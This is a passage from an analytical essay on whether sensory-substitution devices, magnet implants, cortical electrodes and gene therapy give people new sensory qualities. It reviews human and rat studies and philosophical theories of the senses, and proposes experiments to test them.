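If senses are classified by the physical stimulus or the things perceived, the wearers arguably have a new one. They can find a live cable in a wall of identical cables by waving a hand near it. Strohmeier and McIntosh mention reports that people need weeks or months to interpret what they feel, which suggests that they learn to perceive fields rather than just notice a finger twitching. Describing an invisible form in front of one's hand also sounds like distal attribution.

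Nearly everything wearers say about how the sensation feels, as opposed to what they learn from it, would also describe a vibrating phone or a foot that has fallen asleep. Three wearers said that friends could feel the vibration too, by touching or squeezing the wearer's hand near a strong field. The friends had no implant and no practice, and were presumably feeling ordinary vibration.

The technician compared the sensation to a limb falling asleep. He also said it was very hard to explain, which a defender of the sixth sense could take as a sign of a new quality, but ordinary pins and needles are hard to describe too. A better test would compare the magnet with a small mechanical vibrator adjusted to press on the same tissue in the same way. If wearers couldn't tell which of the two was buzzing, it would be very hard to argue that magnetism has a feel of its own. If they could, the experimenter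 would still have to rule out small differences in where the two devices pressed.

Magnets implanted in muscle produce a different sensation. *Magnetic muscle implants help amputees feel coordinated prosthetic hand movements* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a 34-year-old man who had lost a hand and had magnets implanted in three muscles in the remaining part of that forearm. When researchers vibrated a magnet, he felt his missing hand open or close, and he said this did not feel like touch. The sensation was most vivid at about 80 Hz, a frequency that people with a magnet under the skin of the hand feel as a buzz or a pull.

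Müller's rule about nerves would predict this, since a magnet in the skin excites nerves of touch while one in a muscle excites nerves that normally signal movement. The result is harder to explain with the sensorimotor theory, because the man felt movement while sitting with his arm in a frame and with no control over the vibration. O'Regan and Noë could reply that he had learned what moving a hand is like over many years before the amputation. Either way, he felt something he had felt before, and nothing in his account suggests that he felt magnetism.

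### A brain response without a reported feeling

Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for a magnetic sense in people without implants. They rotated a magnetic field about as strong as the earth's around their participants and recorded brain activity from the scalp. Keyser (2024) summarises the result in *Finding Our Way Back* and describes a smaller copy of the chamber Wang and colleagues used.

The participant sits still on a wooden chair, shielded from radio noise, while large surrounding coils turn the magnetic field. In Keyser's copy, the field had a strength of about 35 microtesla and sloped downwards at 60 degrees, as it does at northern latitudes, while its horizontal direction turned through 90 degrees. To someone with a magnetic sense, this would be like turning from north-east to north-west without moving. The experimenter can switch the coils to a sham setting from another room without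 changing the computer or amplifiers.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly ten cycles a second, weakened after certain rotations of the magnetic field. This rhythm typically weakens when people process something they see or hear, or work on a task. The participants were not aware of the rotations. The effect occurred only when the field sloped downwards, as it does in the northern hemisphere, where they lived. This makes electrical interference from the coils a less likely explanation, because such interference would not obviously depend on the direction of the slope.

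Keyser also raises the possibility that the drop in alpha might be a reaction to conflicting signals and not part of a genuine magnetic sense. The field indicated that the person had turned, while her balance organs indicated that she hadn't. But this conflict can only arise if the brain registers the field, so the explanation casts doubt on what the response is for, but not on the more surprising claim that there is a response at all.

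The history of the subject is the more serious reason for caution. Decades of tests mostly found no effect of magnetic fields on human behaviour, and Keyser notes that some of the tests that did find one gave different results when researchers repeated them. A striking new result therefore needs confirmation from independent laboratories.

Keyser's own pilot experiments don't provide that. Two of his supervisors, Joseph Kirschvink and Shinsuke Shimojo, had worked on the 2019 study. Keyser was also the only participant, and he knew what he hoped to find. He tried to train the supposed sense with a headband that converts changes in the field into vibration. He reports that after an hour's training, his brain's sensitivity to the field had changed and he relied more on the field when judging visual motion. These results can justify a proper experiment, but they are weak evidence of an effect.

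He also points to people whose languages use compass directions where English uses "left" and "right". Speakers of one such language could point to landmarks up to hundreds of kilometres away with an average error of about 14 degrees. The linguist Stephen Levinson attributes this to a lifetime of keeping track of directions, which the language requires. Keyser suggests that a magnetic sense may help. One could test this by putting the speakers in the chamber, turning the field, and seeing whether they pointed in a different direction. Even if they did, the field might be affecting their judgement of where north was without their feeling it.

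### Why reporting nothing doesn't prove feeling nothing

A person with a fingertip magnet feels a buzz, but the buzz is a sensation of touch. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the brain apparently responded to the magnetic field without the help of touch, and nobody reported a sensory quality. The participants may well have experienced nothing. Similarly, in the patients who had lost the visual cortex in one hemisphere, visual areas responded to light that the patients didn't know was there.

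But a person can also fail to report an experience because it was too faint or too brief to remember when asked. The man with magnets in his forearm sometimes had to concentrate hard to notice his phantom hand moving, although he could detect the vibration within about 40 milliseconds. If the researchers had asked him only whether anything had caught his attention, he might have said no.

She may also mistake the experience for something else. Outside the laboratory, the field turns relative to a person's head only when she turns or when something magnetic moves nearby. If the rotating field in the chamber gave her a slight feeling of turning, she could put it down to shifting in her chair. And many people who are unsure whether they felt anything cautiously say they didn't.

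Experimenters can deal with this kind of caution by making people guess. Suppose a participant sits through 200 pairs of intervals, with a real rotation of the field in one interval of each pair and a sham in the other, and has to say which was real. By chance she would get about 100 right, give or take 7. If she got 120 right while insisting that she felt nothing, the field would be influencing her answers, but we couldn't tell from her score whether she was guessing from a faint experience she didn't trust or from no experience at all. If she then said that the real rotations made her feel very slightly as if she was turning, the new input would have produced a familiar quality.

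## Signals delivered directly to the brain

People with fingertip magnets and new belt wearers both feel a buzz. Both devices press on the skin, so the familiar feeling may come from the skin's receptors and nerves, whatever the brain later does with the signal. Electrodes in the brain bypass the skin's receptors and send a small current into the cortex, which makes nearby neurons fire. Magnetic pulses also bypassed the skin when they made some blind tongue-display users feel touches on the tongue, but the display had already been stimulating their tongues for a week.

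### Electrodes in the human touch cortex

The review *Neuroprosthetics* traces this work to Penfield and Boldrey, who mapped the brain's touch and movement areas in people with epilepsy in 1937. In 2016 and 2018, two research groups implanted long-lasting electrode arrays in the touch cortex of paralysed people. One aim is to let a person feel what a robotic hand is holding.

People in these earlier studies mostly described ordinary bodily feelings, such as pressure, tapping, warmth or goosebumps. They called some less natural sensations "tingle", "pins and needles" or "electrical". *Proprioceptive and cutaneous sensations in humans elicited by intracortical microstimulation* describes a participant who also had sensations of the arm's position or movement, often at higher currents. According to *The Neurophysiological Representation of Imagined Somatosensory Percepts in Human Cortex*, one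 participant's most common sensations were naturalistic. The stimulation brought back sensations that this person had not felt in the paralysed parts of the body since the injury, so they were not new.

The current makes neighbouring neurons fire together in a way that ordinary touch does not. If an unusual pattern of activity were enough to produce a new quality, this stimulation might well produce one, and a person might call it "unnatural". But most people have had pins and needles, and anyone who has licked a battery has some idea of what "electrical" feels like, so these words may describe familiar sensations.

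In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025) tried to produce more lifelike sensations by letting three men with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) design their own. The men had injured their spinal cords 10, 12 and 35 years before receiving their implants, and they had vivid ideas of what ordinary objects should feel like. Each had two small electrode arrays in the touch cortex, from which the team chose three electrodes that reliably produced a feeling in his right hand.

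A tablet showed a picture of a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key. When the man stroked the picture with his left hand, the three electrodes came on in turn, so that the feeling moved across his right hand. He could adjust four settings:

- the strength of the current;
- the number of pulses per second;
- how much stronger the current was at the start and end of a contact than in the middle;
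- how long each electrode stayed on after he had moved past its part of the picture.

The third setting imitates the natural response of the touch cortex, which is about fifteen times stronger when contact begins than while it continues. Each setting had ten levels, giving 10,000 combinations. The team shuffled the controls before every trial, so he had to search by feel.

At the end of the session, the experimenters replayed the patterns he had made, showing a grey rectangle instead of the picture, and he said which of the five objects each pattern matched. Someone guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They repeated the test three to seventeen weeks later with a selection of patterns from different days.

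| Participant | Correct on the same day | Correct weeks later | Median satisfaction with his sensations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 36% | 22% | 68% |
| P3 | 22% | 19% | 85% |
| C1 | 37% | 25% | 91% |

P2 and C1 did better than chance on the same day, though they were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. P3 did not, perhaps because he spent only about two and a half minutes on each search, while the others spent six or seven.

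P2 and C1 might have passed the test by memory. A man who had made a strong, slow pattern for the key could recognise it later that day without its feeling anything like metal. Verbaarschot and colleagues reply that if the men had only wanted distinct patterns, they could easily have made five by varying the current. Their low scores suggest that they were attempting something harder. Their mistakes also made some sense. P2 and C1 picked an object of the right softness 66 and 81 per cent of the time, when random choices would be right about 52 per cent of the time. (The paper also claims that the men confused objects more often the more alike those objects feel, but that correlation was weak and not significant.)

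The later test is harder to reconcile with lifelike sensations. Before it, the men could review all the patterns with the correct pictures on the screen, yet their overall scores were still no better than chance. If a pattern felt like stroking a cat, one would expect it to still feel like that a few weeks later. But the effect of the electrodes may have changed in the meantime, or fifteen patterns may have been too many to keep apart.

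### How a picture can supply the words

The men's descriptions sound much more impressive than their scores. C1 said that one cat sensation had a "smooth silkiness" and a sort of warmth. P2, the least satisfied of the three, called a towel sensation "tingly, but not quite tappy" and said it reminded him of roughness. P3 said he had found "the perfect apple", which was light, smooth, curved, and a little cool and wet. Yet P3 was the one who could not reliably match his patterns to their objects. Both he and C1 were almost completely certain of their answers, whether they were right or wrong.

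Each man gave his description just after trying to make a sensation fit a picture. Verbaarschot and colleagues accept that someone who touches a picture of a cat and has to create the feeling of a cat is likely to call the result soft, warm and hairy. They think ordinary life is not so different, since a person stroking a cat can usually see it and has learned what to call the feeling. That is true, but a person with normal touch can also tell a cat from a key without looking.

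The researchers checked whether the picture affected the men's ratings. The men rated the sensations for softness, temperature and so on, first without a picture and later with the one they thought matched best. The ratings changed significantly only for P3, whose patterns were the least distinct. C1's and P3's ratings became more consistent with a picture. So the picture probably contributed much of what P3 felt for the apple, and less of what the other two men felt. A more direct check would be to show a man the picture of the cat while replaying the pattern he had made for the key. If he still said "silky", the word would have come from the picture.

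Knowing the object may also change what a person attends to. When people receive stimulation passively, with nothing to look at, they tend to describe their skin, with words like "pressure" and "vibration". These men were exploring an object and described its texture and temperature. Bach-y-Rita's volunteers made a similar shift when they took control of the camera. In both studies, the sensation could be the same tingle whether people receive it passively or use it to explore.

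Warmth is the most interesting word on the list because the electrodes were in a part of the touch cortex that processes signals from receptors for mechanical contact, so warmth might lie outside its usual range. The pictures can't fully explain the reports of warmth, because people in earlier studies reported it without them. But activity can spread from the electrodes to connected areas, and Verbaarschot and colleagues caution that the sensations need not have felt warm or cold. In any case, warmth was not a new sensory quality for any of the three men.

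The experiment was also a poor way to find a new quality, because it asked the men to look for familiar ones. If P2 had found a setting that felt like nothing he knew, he would have moved on, because it would not have helped him reproduce the feel of toast. Researchers could instead let people explore the 10,000 combinations and stop at anything they had never felt before.

*Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* describes a method that depends less on vocabulary. Three people with spinal injuries felt a real press on a part of the hand that still had sensation, then said which of two electrical patterns felt more like it. They judged a simple pattern that imitated natural brain activity to be closer on 32 per cent of the electrodes. This comparison only ranks the two patterns, and both may have felt quite unlike a real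 press. The 2026 review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* still gives numbness, tingling and pressure as examples of what people feel, and warns against treating such sensations as a full reconstruction of natural ones.

### Rats that find infrared lamps

In the human studies, the touch cortex received signals meant to feel like touch. In *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013) instead sent the touch cortex of six rats a signal about infrared light, which rats can't see.

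The rats first learned to get water by poking their noses into whichever of three ports had its visible-light lamp on. The team then fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and put electrodes in the whisker area of her touch cortex. The stronger the infrared light at the detector, the more pulses per second the electrodes delivered, up to 400. The pulses therefore came faster when a rat turned towards an infrared lamp or approached it.

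At first, the rats poked ports at random and sometimes scratched their faces when the current came on. Over about 26 days, they began to sweep their heads from side to side, as if searching, and their accuracy rose from 41 to 93 per cent. In two of the rats, the researchers occasionally left the lamp on but switched off the current. Accuracy fell from 69 to 8 per cent, mostly because the rats didn't choose a port. This means they weren't finding the lamps by sight. They also did worse when the pulses came at a constant rate, which suggests that they were using differences in brightness to find the source.

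Thomson and colleagues think the rats first took the current for an unexpected touch on the whiskers and later treated it as coming from something in the room, which in a person would be distal attribution. But the rats may have stopped scratching simply because it didn't help. And a rat that felt a twitch in her whiskers could learn to turn her head until the twitching was fastest, and would then behave just like a rat that perceived something in the room.

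Recordings from the touch cortex also don't show whether the new signal produced a new kind of sensation. Of 76 neurons in two trained rats, 63 still responded when a puff of air moved the whiskers, and 52 of those also responded to the current. The new signal had therefore not replaced the old one. It may have felt like touch because it used the same cells, or those cells may have contributed to two different experiences.

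The researchers say they can't tell whether the rats experienced a new sense or learned what a touch meant. In The Brains Blog's *I can feel the light!*, Thomson explains that he and his colleagues used "perceive" to include unconscious perception. They suggested that experiments with people who use substitution devices could address the question, and cited the people in the palm study who saw lights, none of whom was blind from birth. When Thomson asked about users blind from birth, Meijer replied below the post that, as far as he knew, they experienced nothing like light, though as the inventor of The vOICe he would presumably have been glad to report otherwise.

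Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, later sent the infrared signal to the visual cortex instead. Rats that had already learned the task with visible lamps typically learned the infrared version on the first day, whereas rats that received the signal in the touch cortex took about four days. One would expect this if current in the visual cortex made the rats see something like light, since they already knew what to do when they saw a light. That would be a case of cortical dominance, because the new signal would produce a familiar quality. But the rats might also have transferred the rule without the two signals feeling alike, as a driver who knows to stop for a red light soon learns to stop for a whistle.

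An experimenter could train rats to press one lever for light and another for a touch on the whiskers, then switch on the infrared signal and see which one they press. This would be similar to the test given to the rewired ferrets, and as with the ferrets, the rats' choice would not rule out an entirely new experience.

### Blind rats with a compass

Norimoto and Ikegaya (2015) gave rats a signal more like the belt's. They sewed the rats' eyelids shut and connected a digital compass on the head to two electrodes in the visual cortex. One electrode delivered a pulse when the rat faced north, and the other when it faced south.

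In the first test, food was always in the east arm of a T-shaped maze, which the rats entered from either the north or the south. According to Discover's *Blind rats see again with compass implant*, the rats had 20 trials a day for nine days, and by the fifth day they chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time, much like sighted rats. Technology Networks' *Geomagnetic visual prosthesis helps blind rats find their way* reports that their accuracy fell back to chance when the compass was off.

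A rat can pass this test without a sense of direction. East is on her right when she enters facing north and on her left when she enters facing south, so she can turn right after one pulse and left after the other without knowing that the pulses relate to north. Discover mentions this possibility and compares it to a dog that sits when its owner points.

The second test is better evidence that the signal helped the rats learn about space. In a more complicated maze with several starting points, blind rats with the compass soon did about as well as sighted rats, and they still did after the researchers switched it off. They had apparently learned the maze's layout. But since they no longer needed the signal, their success can't show what the signal felt like, or whether they felt anything. The same problem applies to the people who found north in the virtual city with their belts switched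 off.

Norimoto mentions in Vice's *This Brain Implant Gives Blind Rats a Compass-Like Sense of Direction* that the device worked similarly when the electrodes were in the whisker area instead of the visual area. If each area keeps its usual sensory quality, the rats with electrodes in the visual area saw flashes and those with electrodes in the whisker area felt touches. If the quality depends on how the rat uses the signal, both groups may have had the same experience. Both groups found the food similarly well, which is compatible with either explanation, and Norimoto says he doesn't know what the rats saw or felt.

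### People who had never seen colour

A few people with achromatopsia have had treatment that might let them see colour, which would be a new basic sensory quality for them. They are born without working cones, the cells in the eye that make colour vision and sharp daylight vision possible. They see with their rods, which are normally used in dim light, and the world looks to them like blurry shades of grey.

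McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied four patients who had received a working copy of the faulty gene in one eye. Unlike the electrodes, this treatment used the natural route through the eye and optic nerve, but it added new information from the cones. The patients could also describe what they saw and compare it with what they saw through the untreated eye.

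Standard clinical tests found no colour vision. Then one patient sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers. McKyton recalls in DeMarco's *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* that the patient said it looked "glowing" and asked what colour it was.

 Another patient told her that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen, "like a different dimension".

The team based three tests on these remarks. In the first, patients judged how light or dark various colours looked. Red looks very dark to people who see only with rods, because rods barely respond to it. If "glowing" just meant brighter, red should have looked lighter through the treated eye. It did for the fourth patient, a seven-year-old, but not for the three adults.

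In the second test, patients looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of various intensities, so they couldn't identify it by lightness alone. They could find a red stripe only with the treated eye. Two patients detected only red, one detected red and yellow, and one adult detected red, yellow and cyan. Expectation can't explain this difference between the eyes, though it might explain why a hopeful patient says that something glows.

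In the third test, the patients looked for a red circle among grey ones. Most people see it at once, however many grey ones there are, but the patients took longer when there were more circles.

So whatever the patients experienced, it didn't stand out immediately as colour ordinarily does. It may also have lacked the relations of similarity between colours. Most people see red as closer to orange than to green, but McKyton told DeMarco that her team didn't yet know whether the patients could tell any colours apart. Red, yellow and cyan might all have produced the same glow. McKyton and colleagues conclude that the patients can perceive the colour of a stimulus, but in a way that is "different and very limited" compared with sighted people.

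The glow may have been new to them. Both patients described it in familiar words, but someone seeing a colour for the first time would have no others. Red may instead have caused a familiar visual effect in an unfamiliar place. The repaired cones would respond to a red flower while the rods hardly did, and a surface that seemed both dark and lit up might well look as if it glowed or stood out from the page. That would be a new combination of qualities the patients already knew.

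To test whether the glow is a new quality, a patient could look at a red patch with her treated eye and adjust a grey patch shown to her untreated eye, changing its brightness, flicker and apparent depth until the two looked alike. If she found a match, the glow would be a familiar quality. If no adjustment worked and she insisted that something was still missing, her report would be much better evidence of a new basic quality than any belt wearer has given.

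The limits may lie partly in the brain. The researchers tested the patients one to three years after treatment, and Medical Xpress (2023) reports little sign that their brains had adapted to process more colour. The child's larger improvement suggests that earlier treatment may work better, though one child is very weak evidence. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* describes four other treated patients, aged 10 to 15. Two of them showed strong evidence that new signals from the cones were reaching the visual cortex, but such signals don't show whether anything looks coloured to the patients.

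Even if the glow is new to these patients, it comes from visual cortex receiving signals from the eye, and this area normally helps to produce colour. The glow would therefore still be within the area's usual range. Clear evidence of a quality outside that range would be, for example, a man with electrodes in his touch cortex who described something unlike touch, temperature or movement and kept recognising it without being told what to expect. The published descriptions from people with implants contain nothing like that, and the rats, which received the strangest signals, can't describe what they sense.

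## What determines the quality users report

An implanted magnet feels like a buzz in the finger. Pins pressing on a palm made seven people see lights. PF experienced soundscapes as rooms, while MT still experienced them as sounds. The table compares the main cases in which people could describe what they felt, so it excludes the rat studies. "Earlier experience" in the table means experience of what the device might be expected to produce, such as sight for a camera device or a feeling of north for a compass.

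| Case | Information supplied | Site stimulated | Earlier experience | Length of use | Reported quality | Behavioural support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to skin, Guarniero | Camera image | Back | Blind from birth | Three weeks | Objects in a flat space, with less and less awareness of the pins | Other users named objects and judged distance |
| Tongue display | Images | Tongue, then visual cortex by magnetic pulse | Some blind from early in life, some later | One week | Pulses felt like touches on the tongue to 4 of 13 blind people | Sighted and blind people did the task equally well |
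| Pins on the palm | Direction of a line | Palm | All who saw lights had perceived light for years | Three months | Lights, in 7 of 18 blind people | Almost no errors, including in people who saw nothing |
| The vOICe, PF and CC | Camera image | Ears | Sight for many years | Years | Scenes with depth; whites and greys for PF | Pulses to the visual cortex impaired object recognition in one of them |
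| The vOICe, MT and AS | Camera image | Ears | Blind from birth | About a year and a half for AS | Sounds, and knowledge of objects | Their own anecdotes |
| Compass belt | North | Waist | None known | Seven weeks | A wider space, and direction as extra information | No significant gain in homing; a later group learned a virtual city better |
| NaviEar | North | Ears | None known | About five days | Bubbling sounds | Faster at the training tasks, with little sign of automatic use |
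| Fingertip magnet | Nearby magnetic fields | Fingertip | None known | Varied | Buzz, tingle or tug, sometimes with a shape in space | Detected weak alternating fields |
| Rotating magnetic field | Direction of the field | None known | None known | One experiment | None | Weaker alpha rhythm, but no test of behaviour |
| Electrodes in the touch cortex | Feel of pictured objects | Touch cortex | Normal touch before injury | Several sessions | Pressure, tingling, warmth, texture | Two of three men matched patterns to objects better than chance |
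| Gene therapy for achromatopsia | Signals from cones | Retina | Sight without colour | One to three years | Red that glows or stands apart | Found a red stripe among greys with the treated eye only |

Practice alone doesn't explain the differences. A week on the tongue display changed what some people felt, while AS described no pictures after a year and a half. Accuracy doesn't explain them either, because the people in the palm study who saw nothing were also nearly perfect at the task. Even within one study, people with similar histories reported different things. For the tongue display, Deroy and Auvray report that three of eight early-blind people and one of five late-blind people felt the touches.

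### Nerves and brain areas

Müller's rule, that the quality depends on which nerves carry the signal, fits implanted magnets best. A magnet under the skin feels like a buzz, while one in a forearm muscle feels like the hand moving. The rule fits the palm study worst, because the pins excited touch nerves, yet one girl saw a white line and said she didn't feel it. If the signal had spread to her visual cortex, as a defender of the rule could reply, the nerves in her palm would no longer explain what she experienced.

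An experimenter could test whether the nerves determine the quality by training the same late-blind people on two devices that carry the same camera image, one through the tongue and one through the ears. If the nerves determine it, the first device should keep feeling like tingling and the second sounding like tones, however skilled people become. If the quality comes from something the devices share, such as the picture or the user's memories of sight, the experiences should become more alike.

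The view that the brain area receiving the signal determines the quality better explains why men with electrodes in their touch cortex felt touches although nothing had touched their skin. It fits the tongue study least well, since pulses to the visual cortex felt like touch. A defender could suppose that the pulses spread to the touch cortex, but the view becomes very hard to test if defenders can always attribute the quality to activity in another area.

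A fairer test would repeat the rat compass experiment in people who already have electrodes in the visual or touch cortex for medical reasons. Once they had learned to find north, they could, unlike the rats, say whether the pulses produced flashes or touches. If the people with electrodes in the visual cortex and those with electrodes in the touch cortex came to describe the same experience, that would be evidence that its quality depends on skill or the structure of the signal rather than on the brain area stimulated.

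### Skill and structure

The sensorimotor theory best fits the results from Bach-y-Rita's chair, where users talked about objects instead of their backs when they controlled the camera themselves. It fits the palm study much less well, because people there had no control over the lines and still reported one of the largest changes in the table.

Weeks of use are also a poor measure of the mastery that the theory requires. König and colleagues mention a belt wearer, blind from birth, whose gains depended on which navigation strategy they used. Training in a strategy suited to the belt greatly increased those gains.

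The best comparison would let half the users control a camera and play each of the others a recording of the exact patterns a partner had produced. If only the users who controlled the camera stopped feeling the patterns on their skin and started perceiving objects, that result would provide the evidence that has been missing for the sensorimotor theory.

The quality may also follow the structure of the information, meaning the relations a signal preserves, such as what is above, beside or in front of what. The best example is CC, to whom cars seemed to climb a building because the sound preserved height in the image. Structure also explains which properties users of the early touch devices could judge. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* lists position, size, shape, number, orientation, and the direction and speed of movement, all of which a coarse moving pattern can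 convey.

MT and AS are the worst case, because they listened to the same kind of soundscape as PF but described sounds. Poor skill with the code might explain their descriptions, but people blind from birth can use detailed soundscapes. *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution* used images of 25,344 pixels, about six times as many as in The vOICe's basic 64 by 64 grid, and reports that proficient users can tell shapes apart, identify objects and locate them.

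An experimenter could test structure by shuffling the tones. In the normal code, neighbouring rows of the picture have neighbouring pitches. In a shuffled code, each row would keep one fixed tone, but the rows would be in random order of pitch, so a smoothly sloping line would sound like a jumble. The code would lose no information, and a computer could recover the picture just as easily. If late-blind people eventually learned both codes equally well and saw pictures with both, the preserved relations would not be what produces the visual quality. (Learning the shuffled code might take a very patient volunteer.)

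### Memories of sight

Stored imagery best explains GB's impression of a brown front door and also fits PF's pictures. But remembering sight isn't enough to make a device produce pictures, since the sighted participants in the palm study saw nothing. Memory isn't necessary for a visual quality either, if the glow that the achromatopsia patients described really is a first experience of colour.

The most informative comparison would be between someone who went blind after having ordinary colour vision and someone who went blind after a lifetime of achromatopsia, though such people are hard to find. Both would remember seeing, but only the first would remember colours. They could train on the EyeMusic, which encodes colour. If only the first person came to see colours, memory would be a much better explanation than the structure of the signal or skill in using it.

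Everyone in the table who reported lights or pictures from a substitution device had once been able to see light. For PF and GB, either visual memories or the effect of early sight on the visual cortex could plausibly explain the reports. The effect on the cortex seems the better explanation for some of the people in the palm study, because they had lost most of their sight at the age of one or three, when they would have had few visual memories.

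Most of the remaining reports describe buzzing, bubbling or tingling, which is roughly what one would expect from the stimulated nerves. Skill and structure better explain what an experience is *about*, such as a disc in front of the user or a dome around a fan. It is harder to explain the report from the belt wearer who described direction as separate from both sight and the mental map. Skill may explain why direction was always available, but none of the five accounts describes what, if anything, it felt like.

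### What people can put into words

All of this evidence relies on what people said, and someone who experiences a new quality has only old words for it, as the achromatopsia patients may have found with red. People can also use visual words without having had a visual experience. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* describes interviews about near-death and out-of-body experiences in which nine of fourteen early-blind people claimed to have seen. The interviewees' reports included tunnels and a radiant light. They may have experienced something visual, but people expect tunnels and lights in such stories, and a blind person can learn to describe them without experiencing anything visual.

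Volunteers for these experiments often hope for a change, and researchers tend to choose articulate people. Deroy and Auvray point out that Guarniero, whose few sentences have played a large part in the philosophical debate, was a philosophy student. In the belt study, the researchers told both the wearers and the control group to pay attention to space, but only the wearers' ratings of space perception rose. Attention alone therefore probably didn't cause the rise, though expectation might have.

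The timing of interviews also affects what users report. A wearer interviewed only after seven weeks has to compare how the belt feels now with her memory of how it felt at the start, and if she believes she has changed, she may remember the first day as more ordinary than it was. Weekly interviews reduce this problem, but she also learns from them what the interviewer finds interesting. The interviews recommended in *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* are most accurate about single occasions, whereas brain imaging usually averages over much longer periods, so it is difficult to match a description to the corresponding brain activity.

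Even a sincere and careful report can be ambiguous. If a belt wearer says in week six, "It is not like vibration," she may be experiencing a new sensory quality. Alternatively, she may have stopped paying attention to the vibration at her waist, which feels exactly as it always did. Or she may be describing what she perceives rather than how it feels, just as a man on the phone says he hears his mother rather than a vibrating piece of plastic. In that case, she means that she perceives a direction, which is nothing like a vibration, even if she perceives it through an ordinary buzz.

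An interviewer could ask a user who wears a vibrating belt all day to concentrate on her waist and compare the sensation there with a phone buzzing in her pocket. If the two feel the same, a shift of attention or a new object of perception is enough to explain her report of a new quality. If she can't feel any buzz, a new quality becomes more plausible, although her skin may simply have become less sensitive to the constant vibration.

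### Asking how alike two experiences are

People can often say how similar two experiences are even when they can't describe either one. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, explain how researchers use such judgements to map a "quality space", in which similar experiences lie close together. Participants rate pairs of stimuli, pick the odd one out of three, or arrange the stimuli by similarity. Software then arranges points so that the distances between them match the answers. Colours, for example, fit into a three-dimensional space of hue, brightness and saturation.

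The same method could work for the belt. Imagine that wearers rate how alike various sensations feel, from 0 for completely different to 10 for identical. Some are belt signals, some are ordinary vibrations from the same motors with the compass disconnected, and some are tones. These are invented averages:

| Pair | Week one | Week seven |
|---|---|---|
| Two belt signals | 8 | 8 |
| Two ordinary vibrations | 8 | 8 |
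| Two tones | 8 | 8 |
| A belt signal and an ordinary vibration | 8 | 2 |
| A belt signal and a tone | 1 | 1 |
| An ordinary vibration and a tone | 1 | 1 |

In week one, the belt signals and the ordinary vibrations form a single group, far from the tones. By week seven, the belt signals form their own group. If a wearer had only learned what the buzzing meant, and rated only how it felt, they should still have given the fourth pair about 8.

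But she might have been rating what the signals mean. The belt signals all indicate north, and the other vibrations indicate nothing, so she could reasonably call the two kinds different. Fleming and Shea raise a similar problem for faces, emotions and thoughts, where judged similarity may not depend only on how the experiences feel. The test could check for this by including an arrow on a screen and a voice saying "north". If the belt signals moved closer to these in her ratings, she was probably grouping by meaning.

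A volunteer's hope that the belt will work could also affect her ratings. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, bases quality spaces on just noticeable differences, the smallest differences a person can detect. Detection has right and wrong answers, so she can't improve her score just by hoping. However, she might be able to tell two signals apart even if they don't differ in the way the experimenter cares about.

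A separate group could also be a new combination, such as a buzz with a mental picture of the street plan. A new basic quality also needn't form a separate group. Somebody seeing red for the first time might place a red patch fairly close to a grey one, because both have a shape, a size and a brightness. The test is therefore better at finding a whole new family of experiences than a new quality within an existing family.

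Fleming and Shea discuss a stronger version of the quality-space idea, in which the character of each experience depends partly on the whole space of possible experiences. On this view, a creature whose only possible experience was one flash of light would not see it as having any particular colour. If that's right, an achromatopsia patient for whom red, yellow and cyan all produce the same glow could experience a new quality that still isn't what other people call red.

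### Does the question depend on the senses?

Wadle, in *Sensory Modalities and Novel Features of Perceptual Experiences*, argues that a closely related question is badly formed. Philosophers ask whether some experiences have "novel features", which belong to none of the five familiar senses on its own. The flavour of mint is a popular candidate because it may be more than a smell, a taste and a coolness in the mouth. Answering the question requires a rule for when a feature belongs to a sense. Wadle says the rule must decide every case, fit obvious examples such as colour belonging to sight, leave a question worth debating, and refer to the stimulation of sensory mechanisms.

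The only fully developed rule Wadle finds is O'Callaghan's. Roughly, a feature belongs to hearing if hearing alone *could* have produced it from the same stimulus. The word "could" makes the rule too permissive. Some deaf musicians distinguish pitches by touching a vibrating surface, and this might conceivably feel the way pitch sounds. Under the rule, pitch would then belong to touch as well as hearing.

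Changing "could" to "would" excludes too much. In the McGurk effect, a person watches someone mouth "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and she hears "da". Hearing alone would have given her "ba", so under the new wording the "da" would not belong to hearing, though she obviously hears it. Allowing a slightly different stimulus fixes this case, because a recording of "da" would produce the same experience. It doesn't fix ventriloquism, where sight can give a voice a more precise location than hearing alone ever could.

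Wadle then lets us attribute to hearing any feature of the same general kind as one it could produce, but this only works if we know how general the kind should be. In Wadle's example, an alien named Lexi tastes soft drinks when she hears certain names. If the kind is "tastes", we can wrongly attribute the taste of the coffee she is drinking to her hearing. Narrowing the kind to "tastes of soft drinks" avoids this mistake, but an equally narrow kind brings back the problem with ventriloquism.

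The last of Wadle's eight revisions handles these examples better, but applying it requires knowing how information flows through the sensory mechanisms and when it becomes conscious. Wadle argues that this knowledge would already explain the experience, so calling a feature "visual", "tactile" or "novel" would add nothing. Wadle would rather study the mechanisms than sort experiences by sense.

Wadle accepts that a few long-term users of substitution devices may have rudimentary experiences typical of another sense, but says that parts of that other sense must then be helping to process the signal. Whether touch has produced a visual quality therefore depends on whether we count the recruited visual cortex as part of touch, though that choice doesn't change the experience itself, such as the white line that the girl in the palm study saw.

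O'Callaghan (2021) is more optimistic about distinguishing the senses. *Senses as Capacities* treats a sense as a set of abilities to perceive things, and distinguishes senses by the kind of information they extract and the medium that carries it. On this account, trained users of Bach-y-Rita's device have a limited form of vision, because they use it to get information about distant objects from light. But the feel of an experience is not essential to this classification, so a user could count as seeing even if she felt only pins. Even if O'Callaghan is right about the senses, we would still have to ask what the user's experience is like.

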